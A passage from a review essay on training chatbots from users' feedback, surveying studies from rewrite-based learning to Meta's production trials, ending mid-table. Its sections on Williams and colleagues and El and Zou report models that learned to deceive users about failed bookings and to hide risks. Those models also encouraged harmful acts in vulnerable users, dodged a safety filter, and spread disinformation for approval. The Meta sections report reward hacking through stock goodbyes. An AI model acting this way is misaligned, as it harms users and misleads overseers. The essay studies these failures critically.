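Suppose an office that preferred titles and surnames comes to prefer first names. An online method with a frozen judge would keep training the model to use titles, probably more effectively than an offline method would. Discounting old votes, as NS-DPO does, would help only if new votes were arriving. Many online methods rely on an AI judge because it is cheap and responds immediately. These methods address policy shift but can't detect a change in what people want.

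### Rewriting answers after a complaint

Users' replies could supply new human judgements without anyone pressing a feedback button. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned conversations from WildChat into preference pairs. By their count, 27% of user messages asked the model to try again and gave some feedback, while about 1% praised it.

When a user complained, the model used the complaint to rewrite its answer. The rewrite became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one, and the model trained on the pair with DPO. When the user gave no useful reply, the model instead wrote 64 answers to the request, and a reward model scored them using a summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

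For each method, Jin and colleagues trained a comparison model without the information from users. One learned from rewrites made without seeing the complaint or the original answer, and the other learned from scores that ignored the user's preferences. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 chose each model's answer over ChatGPT's original in conversations held back from training. The last column gives length-corrected results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests.

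| Training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Wins in users' conversations | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the training below | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Scores that ignore the user | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Scores that use the user's preferences | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on what users had said. Rewriting alone added 13.8 points in users' conversations, and including the complaints added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the complaints added half a point. Comparing against rewriting alone is a better test than comparing against the starting model, which would not separate the effect of the complaints from that of rewriting. Ten human raters preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's about 73% of the time, but that figure does not separate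 the two effects either.

The data also put users' replies at a disadvantage. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages and had the Llama model write new answers. A complaint could therefore concern a fault that the new answer didn't have. Complaints about the model's own answers might be more useful.

Filtering made a larger difference than the complaints did. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and other low-quality pairs. Training on rewrites added 23.4 points in users' conversations, but only 2.5 without the filters. The researchers wanted to remove harmful or inconsistent feedback, but they also list signals "misaligned with common expectations" as noise. Such a filter could remove the unusual preferences that wide deployment is supposed to reveal, and if its reward model is out of date, it could reject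 complaints that reflect a new preference.

Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from 10 users, which supports the case for collecting feedback widely. The researchers also tested reasoning, using simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated feedback relied on mistakes that human annotators had already marked, and real users often can't locate such mistakes themselves.

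### Learning from what the model would have said

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with rewrites and reward models. Their method, a form of self-distillation, asks how the model would have rated its own words had it known how the user would reply. It goes through the original answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and calculates:

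signal = log(probability given the prompt and the reply ÷ probability given the prompt alone)

Training makes a token more likely when the signal is positive and less likely when it is negative. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for only "yes" or "no" and complains when the model answers in a sentence. The extra words have a lower probability when the complaint is included in the model's context, so training discourages them. If the probability of one such word fell from 40% to 10%, its signal would be −1.39. When the user's next message was unrelated to the answer, the signals were close to zero, so a change of subject had little effect on training.

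The researchers trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 real conversations that an earlier project had selected from WildChat because they contained feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it made small gains on every other test. The 4-billion-parameter version improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the larger model gained about half as much on AlpacaEval 2.0. External models had written the answers in the conversations, so all the data was off-policy.

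These comparisons are between the trained models and the same models before training. They don't include a control like Jin and colleagues' rewrites without complaints, so it's harder to tell how much the content of the replies contributed.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested changing preferences, this time with simulated users. One wanted short, casual summaries. After 50 replies, an AI judge with the same preferences chose the trained model's summaries over the original's more than 85% of the time. After 250 replies, the user switched to wanting detailed, professional summaries, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. In another test, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, for 500 replies each. The model learned each new one and retained the earlier ones.

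This is more direct evidence of adaptation than the NS-DPO tests on constructed votes, because the model's own answers changed in response to replies. But in each test, another language model expressed the consistent preference of one user at a time. The tests therefore don't show how a shared model would adapt to users who disagree with each other, or to new users whose preferences differ from those of earlier users.

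### Separating corrections from preferences

A reply can contain both a correction that applies to everyone and a request that applies only to its author. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to treat the two differently in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. Their system first uses the model to split each reply into parts and sort them into three types. A fix is something every valid answer to the original request must do, such as get a fact right or keep to a length limit the user had set. A refinement is compatible with the request but optional, such as a kitchen analogy. The third type is everything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, and the system doesn't train on it.

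The system then trains two adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the rest of the model unchanged. The first learns the fixes as default behaviour, through the same kind of self-distillation that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, with an extra penalty for moving away from the original model. The second learns from the refinements. For each new request, it takes the request and the first adapter's answer as input and either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change.

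Li and colleagues tested this on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. With simulated feedback, the smaller model's average score on new tasks rose from 49.2 to 55.9 out of 100, and the larger one's from 49.8 to 53.2. Self-distillation from whole replies, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, raised the smaller model's score to 49.6 but lowered the larger one's to 48.7, so its benefits seem to depend on the model and the data. When Li and colleagues taught the larger model fixes and refinements together as default behaviour, it scored 51.1, about two points lower than with separate adapters.

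Training on 15,000 real user replies produced smaller gains. The larger model improved by 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and by 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0. On new requests from the same source as the training data, its win rate against the logged answers rose by only about 1 point, according to the reward model from *WildReward*.

An AI annotator judged 97% of simulated replies to be relevant, specific and usable, compared with 50% of real ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the tasks, the figures were 97% and 54%. Tests with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate what a deployed model can learn from the same number of replies. The smaller model classified only 19% of the parts of real replies as fixes, and the rest as optional refinements or of no use in training. This is another reason to doubt that most complaints should change a shared model.

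Li and colleagues also tested two rounds of training. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one batch of simulated feedback, had it answer a second batch of tasks, and trained it again on simulated replies to those answers. All the methods they compared improved in both rounds, and theirs improved the most. This supports the idea that repeated feedback on a model's current answers helps, but two rounds with a cooperative simulated user are very different from continuous deployment.

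None of the three groups breaks down its main results by users' language or country, and their general benchmarks are mostly in English. The experiments show that learning from replies can improve models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on average, but not whether the improvement reaches every group of users or whether much larger models would benefit as much.

### Learning on the job and decay

Two rounds can't reveal errors that build up over months. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 trials, some lasting a simulated year. Each day a small model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to the results. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough for the model to train on that night. The trials differed mainly in which judge they used. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots have.

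In a simulated online shop, the untrained model scored 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose to 63 in two weeks, and it was still 61 after a year in the one trial that ran that long. When the model judged its own work, it reached 55 after a week and fell to 27 after two. Letting it also read the user's words did not prevent the decline. In year-long trials of this kind, the average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day, had fallen to 15 by the fourteenth and ended at 5. Three adapter designs intended to protect earlier learning did not stop the decline either.

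Before training, the model bought something in 19% of test tasks. After two weeks with the accurate judge, it did so in 99%, but the products it bought did not match the requests any better. The models that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything. Because the skill gained or lost was so simple, the results may not apply to subtler skills.

Kongsilp next used a separate, frozen model as the judge, which saw the user's request and reaction but not the work itself. When the model being trained had bought nothing and a polite shopper thanked it for trying before leaving, the second version of the judge wrongly counted this as success. Three of five trials collapsed after training on such reactions on the first night.

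Training on failed attempts was most damaging at the start. Of the 20 shop trials with a separate judge, seven trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never trained on anything. Across 97 two-week trials, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts also tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). That correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first-night comparison is stronger evidence because all the models began at about the same level.

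A third version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five trials scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. These trials had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 under the accurate judge. Too few lessons may have caused the decline, but trials with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the accurate judge to two lessons a day.

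Reading a user's reaction accurately doesn't help if the user doesn't know what happened. In a simulated customer-service task, customers could not see the database in which the model changed their bookings and orders, so they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The judge read their thanks correctly, and as a result 80% of the attempts it chose for training were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Someone who thanks a chatbot for legal advice she can't check is in much the same position.

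Even perfectly accurate lessons could cause forgetting. When the true outcome was used to judge the lessons, the larger model's overall success rate in customer service fell from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its success on those rose from 28% to 35%, but on telecom tasks, which it never trained on, it fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three trials, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise, so the telecom loss is clearer than the airline gain. A company that trained mainly on successful conversations from its largest market could see a similar loss elsewhere.

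In these trials, improvement lasted when training excluded failed attempts and kept receiving enough successful ones. In the shop, however, the models differed in more than their judge, because only those without the accurate judge could retry failed tasks and learn from the comparison. All the users were simulated, and real ones may be more or less polite. Kongsilp proposes also learning from later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, which can reveal a failure the customer could not see at the time. Such evidence arrives late, and no trial has yet shown whether it would prevent the decay.

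## Experiments on models that influence the users who rate them

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what the simulated users wanted, and nothing the model wrote could change it. Real people learn from a chatbot's answers. If a model keeps recommending the use of first names and an office comes to prefer them as a result, the developer will record preference drift and retrain the model to follow a change that the model itself caused.

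### Predictions that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to such changes is to retrain the model repeatedly.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a lower error on the data that model's deployment produces. In an example adapted from one about a biased coin, suppose 70% of staff would prefer first names if no model had advised them, and actual support rises by 1 point for every 10 points by which the model's prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 70% raises support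 to 72%. Retraining moves the prediction to 72%, which raises support to 72.2%, and with further retraining both settle at about 72.2%.

A prediction of 75% would raise support to only 72.5%, an error of 2.5 points. Yet its average squared error on individual choices would be slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2000 against 0.2006), because people's choices are easier to predict when more of them agree. The "optimal" model does better by making opinion more one-sided. Neither model is necessarily good for the staff, because both are defined only by how well they predict the staff's choices.

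Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and curves strongly enough around its minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

### When retraining recovers the original signal

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can work even when the model's influence is strong. The argument assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model can't affect, such as an answer's quality, and partly on the model's last prediction. If training also penalises large predictions, each round gives:

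new prediction = (quality + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

Here β is the strength of the model's influence (not of the KL penalty), and δ is the strength of the penalty on large predictions. Suppose β is 2 and answers A and B have qualities of 2 and 1, but the first model wrongly predicts 0 and 6. Without a penalty, the next predictions are 2 and 13, then 6 and 27, and B's lead keeps growing. With δ at 4, the next predictions are 0.4 and 2.6, and A overtakes B in the fourth round. The predictions settle at 0.67 and 0.33, the same two-to-one ratio as the true qualities.

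The ratio recovers only if the model influences ratings of both answers equally. If β is 4 for answer B, perhaps because B flatters people, the predictions settle at 0.67 for A and 1 for B, even though B is the worse answer.

The formula can also be used to measure influence. With the penalty, the prediction for B goes from 6 to 2.6 to 1.24, so the second change is 0.4 times the first. Multiplying 0.4 by 1 + δ gives 2, the value of β. But Hardt shows that this calculation fails without further assumptions if the stable part of the outcome, or the model's influence on the outcome, changes between rounds. A developer therefore can't rely on it when users are also changing their minds for other reasons.

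### Whose preferences should count

If a model can change what people want, the developer has to decide which of their preferences to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe each person by a cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how she scores an AI's actions, and those actions can change it.

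In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them and scores the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every further showing at +100. Suppose the AI shows him three, and leaving him alone would count as zero:

| Preferences that count | Total score | Cost of this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | −300 | If the developer first records Bob's preferences after his conversion, the AI will try to keep him a conspiracy theorist even if he changes his mind |
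| Current at each showing | +100 | The AI converts Bob against his wishes because his later satisfaction outweighs his first objection |
| Later | +300 | Bob's original objection counts for nothing |

Retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem of outdated preferences, because Bob, once converted, would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF comes closest to favouring later preferences, since people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. NS-DPO also favours Bob's later preferences, because it gives older votes less weight.

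A developer could instead train the AI to optimize only for the immediate reaction. This training would not reward converting Bob, because the benefit comes later, but it would reward clickbait, which pleases people at first and loses their trust afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence in some case or was so restrictive that the AI could do little.

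### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns directly from users' approval. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training and rarely gave harmful answers. In each round, simulated users gave ratings equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on them. The simulated users had weaknesses that the model could exploit:

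| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a trip | Any reply that didn't mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after making the choice | To leave out the risks |
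| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Only in the advice setting did the model change what the user did and then benefit from the user's reaction, and the researchers call that setting unrealistic. In the other three settings, the model mostly learned to satisfy users' existing preferences or deceive them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models can exploit flawed feedback than that they will learn to change people's preferences.

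In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who were vulnerable to manipulation. Vulnerable users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else good advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so a model can identify vulnerable users from other clues. A user's language or country might be one such clue, though the researchers didn't test this.

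The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. In a product with 100 million users, 2% would be 2 million people, yet average approval and test scores might not show a problem.

The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

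The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

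The results also held for Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models tested are now old and far smaller than leading commercial ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a newer study with a different design, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Instructions to remain truthful did not prevent this. The result supports the general concern about training on approval, but El and Zou did not test whether a model singles out a vulnerable minority.

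### What real users approve of

Williams and colleagues didn't test their models on people, partly for ethical reasons. Anthropic's records of real conversations provide some evidence about whether users reward answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* classifies 1.5 million of these conversations by their potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

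Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Training on either signal could therefore reinforce the risky behaviour, as happened with sycophancy in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. However, these findings are observational, and people who seek reassurance may both have riskier conversations and give more generous ratings, whatever the model writes.

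A few conversations showed that users had probably been harmed. Some users sent personal messages Claude had written for them and then regretted it. Others acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still believed the theories when the conversation ended. Like the converted Bob, those who still believed would probably rate the answers well if asked again.

### The lock-in hypothesis

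Repeated influence on many users could also make them more alike. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from the users again, until a false belief becomes hard to dislodge. They first show how this could happen in a mathematical model where each user estimates an unknown quantity from her own noisy evidence and an AI reports the combined estimate. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

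The group becomes permanently confident in a wrong answer if:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.11, the product of the three numbers is 1.21 and the group locks in an error. If both kinds of trust are lowered to 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group reaches the truth. Above the threshold, double counting makes confidence grow exponentially, while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate.

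Having millions of users may not be enough to cross the threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. If the AI gave each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Their model leaves out fact-checking and knowledge that the AI acquires from other sources. Personalisation wouldn't remove the risk, because the same double counting can occur between an AI and a single user.

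The researchers then simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion taken from an online debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy, playing an expert, summarised all the opinions and reported them back. Over 200 rounds on each of four questions, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the researchers told the copies how far to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. Since one model played every role, the convergence may also partly reflect that model's tendencies.

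Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of real users' conversations with the free chatbot behind WildChat. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

More specific evidence comes from three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards each time. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend suggests that the new version had an effect. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for factors such as language and time. All six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

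Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety fell. Something else may have changed at about the same time. Even if the new versions caused the decline, training on users' beliefs may not be the reason, because a new version may also differ in its style, its abilities or the requests it refuses. A user may also write about fewer subjects because she has found the chatbot most useful for one kind of work, rather than because her beliefs have narrowed.

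### Separating the model's influence from other change

Experiments with people can avoid some of these problems. Qiu and colleagues cite several in which writing with a model or talking to one shifted people's opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends such research to participants in the United States, Britain and India, with conversations about public policy, finance and health. It measures changes in beliefs, decisions with real stakes and the model's use of manipulative tactics. Testing several countries is useful because a model might influence people in one region more than in another. Such influence contributes to a feedback loop only if it lasts until people next rate an answer and changes the rating they give.

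Qiu and colleagues recommend long-term randomised trials, which AI companies could run on their own products. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some participants. Suppose a company randomly gives half its users a new model that favours first names and leaves the others with the old one. Before the trial, 40% of each group prefer the answer with first names in a stored pair. A year later, the figures are 55% with the new model and 48% with the old. Of the 15-point rise with the new model, about 7 points come from the difference between the models, and the other 8 would have occurred with the old model too.

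Those 8 points could still include the old model's influence, and a third group that uses no chatbot would help show whether they do. People in different groups may also work together and copy one another's emails, which would make the new model's effect look smaller than it is. Vote counts cannot replace this comparison because they don't show whether the model influenced the votes.

### Legitimate influence

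Measuring influence doesn't show whether it is wrong. Teachers, therapists and friends change what people want, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapist. They also show that the numbers in an example like Bob's aren't enough to judge whether the influence is wrong. The numbers could be the same if the AI were introducing him to exercise, which he disliked at first and later enjoyed, but few people would object to that.

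Bob's approval afterwards isn't enough to justify the influence, because successful manipulation also produces approval. One of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives applies a stricter test, allowing influence only if, under every set of preferences the person might come to hold, they would consider it at least as good as having no AI. The test protects Bob but may be too strict for education. If a student might come to resent mathematics, the test could block lessons that she would value under other preferences she might develop.

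Another approach, used in *Who's in Charge?*, is to look at what the influence does to a person's judgement. The paper counts false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the person's own, and actions that conflict with their values as harms. It doesn't count a change in behaviour, or a decision to defer to someone, as harmful in itself. Whether a value judgement is really the person's own is hard to verify, because people's values can also change for good reasons.

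How the model changes a user's views or behavior is clearer evidence of whether its influence is legitimate. A model that lies about a failed booking acts illegitimately even if the user remains satisfied. Leaving out the risks of smoking is wrong for the same reason, because the user can't weigh risks she isn't told about. Influence is easier to defend when the model gives accurate reasons and the user can question them, refuse the advice and later change her mind. A fair test is whether she would still accept the influence if she knew how it worked and what the model was trained to achieve.

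By that test, a model may explain that a client's staff use first names and let the office decide, but it may not invent a custom because agreeable answers get more approval. Either behavior could produce the same votes for first names, so a developer would have to examine the conversations that preceded the votes before deciding whether to train on those votes.

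## Production trials in consumer chat

Production trials can show how millions of real people respond to a retrained model, which simulated users can't. Meta has run such trials on its own chatbots and published two detailed accounts. In one, it trained its general assistant, Meta AI, to attract heart reactions. In the other, it repeatedly retrained the model behind its AI characters. Both projects used A/B tests, which are better evidence of cause and effect than votes or conversation logs.

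### From heart reactions to a reward

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a feedback signal partly because users who gave them tended to come back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

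The researchers built a training set of a million answers, including 100,000 that users had marked with a heart. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many hearts would take about 100 million messages. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether the user had left a heart, based on the answer and up to ten turns of conversation before it.

This reward model is trained on individual answers, each labelled 1 if it has a heart and 0 if it doesn't, whereas a Bradley-Terry model is trained on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Most satisfied users leave no reaction, so many satisfactory answers are also labelled 0. In a side experiment on public data, a reward model trained on unpaired labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on paired comparisons.

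The finished model scored an answer with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also penalised some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counter it.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as predicted from annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 on safety. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest reward, with the usual KL penalty.

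### More hearts and less help

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million user prompts. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for the larger increase and 0.7% to 19% for the smaller one. But Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although Meta had assigned users, not prompts, to the three versions. One user can leave many hearts, so the correct intervals are probably wider, and the smaller increase might be due to chance.

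Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little if the score is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, which has no zero point, but the differences in score are easier to interpret. A gap of 0.25 predicts that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 predicts about 52%. By this rough estimate, the version with the most hearts was only somewhat less helpful than the original.

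The goodbyes came from the training data, where users often left a heart as they ended a conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the more lightly trained version, but its goodbyes had nearly tripled.

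Goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, adding the word to another 2.1% of messages would raise the total by about 2%. Most of the 28% rise probably came from a change of tone, since the trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should discourage goodbyes unless the user is leaving.

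The researchers also tested whether the reward model could predict users' reactions. They had ten earlier models answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average predicted score with the change in hearts when Meta tested that model on users. The correlation was 0.95. None of these models had been trained directly on hearts, so none had learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

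The forecast also ranked the three trained versions correctly. However, it predicts how many hearts users will leave, whether for good advice or for a well-timed goodbye. A company that relied on this score alone could predict hearts accurately and still release a less helpful model, so Han and colleagues recommend combining it with tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### How Meta retrains its character model

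Meta's AI characters are chatbots with personalities, which users can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. After launch, each cycle went roughly as follows:

1. Software filters private and unsafe material out of users' conversations and discards near-duplicates. It then balances the sample by locale, language, purpose and length of conversation. No character can supply more than 3% of the conversations.
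2. Trained annotators read these conversations, or chat with a character themselves, and pick the more engaging of two answers. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor answers. The developers drop pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to prefer long or decorated answers.
3. The developers train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the choices, along with a second model that reads both answers together and serves as a check. Smaller models predict what users will do, such as replying within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.
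4. In rejection sampling, a language model writes several answers to each recent prompt. The highest-scoring one becomes a training example if its score is high enough.
5. Llama 3.1 learns to imitate these examples, mixed with data on safety and general skills. A small round of DPO then corrects urgent faults in safety and style.
6. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new final answers to stored conversations and trains to raise their reward. The developers favour prompts on which its answers receive widely varying scores, because these are where it has most to learn.
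7. The new version takes a set of fixed tests, and the reward models compare its answers with the previous version's. Meta then runs a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

Users therefore supply most of the conversations, so the loop can learn what a wide population asks. But a much smaller group of annotators makes most of the judgements about which answer is better. In the first step, the developers can match the sample to actual traffic or to their own targets, depending on how much they think each region should count. Nie and colleagues don't publish the resulting shares.

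Meta used predicted replies and thumbs-up only to help choose examples in rejection sampling, because thumbs-up were an unreliable guide to quality. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs preferred long answers to useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, a bias that Nie and colleagues compare to the one behind ChatGPT's sycophancy. The ratio of praise to complaints also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings by recognising the use without judging the answer.

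### Eight releases and one failure

The A/B tests measured two kinds of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a person uses the characters. Depth is the amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who use them at all. The table gives the change from the previous version in each test, and how often the reward model scored the new version's answers higher on users' prompts and on prompts from internal testing.

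| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model wins, users' prompts | Reward-model wins, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
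| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements in both breadth and depth, but their figures show a small fall in breadth for version 8. That fall is within the margin of error, as are several of the gains. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly improved on both measures.

Not all of these gains came from training on feedback. Version 9 let users request images, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 could send images unasked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for its gain. Meta also switched reinforcement learning algorithms at some point, which raised breadth by 1.5% in a separate test. The A/B tests are therefore stronger evidence for the development process as a whole than for the feedback within it.

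Depth can also be misleading because it leaves out people who didn't use the characters during the test. If a new version drove away users who would have sent only a message or two, the average among the remaining users would rise. Breadth would help reveal this loss, so the two figures are more reliable together.

Version 12 scored very highly with the reward model on users' prompts, but people used it less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably, the same failure that Gao and colleagues had produced with a simulated judge. Meta adopted a rule that a new version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%.

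The evidence for that limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 also had win rates above 65% on users' prompts, and both had large gains in engagement. Version 12 is more unusual in having a high win rate on users' prompts while doing worse than its predecessor on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues treat such a gap as another warning sign, but one failed release is too little evidence to set a threshold for either the win rate or the gap.

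### A direct measurement of staleness

The same project provides rare direct evidence of how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. Annotators labelled new pairs of answers in batches. After each batch, Meta trained a reward model on all the labels so far, then tested it on every batch, including later ones. The table shows the share of annotators' choices about existing conversations that each reward model predicted correctly. Random guessing would score 50%.

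| Labels used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| Up to 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
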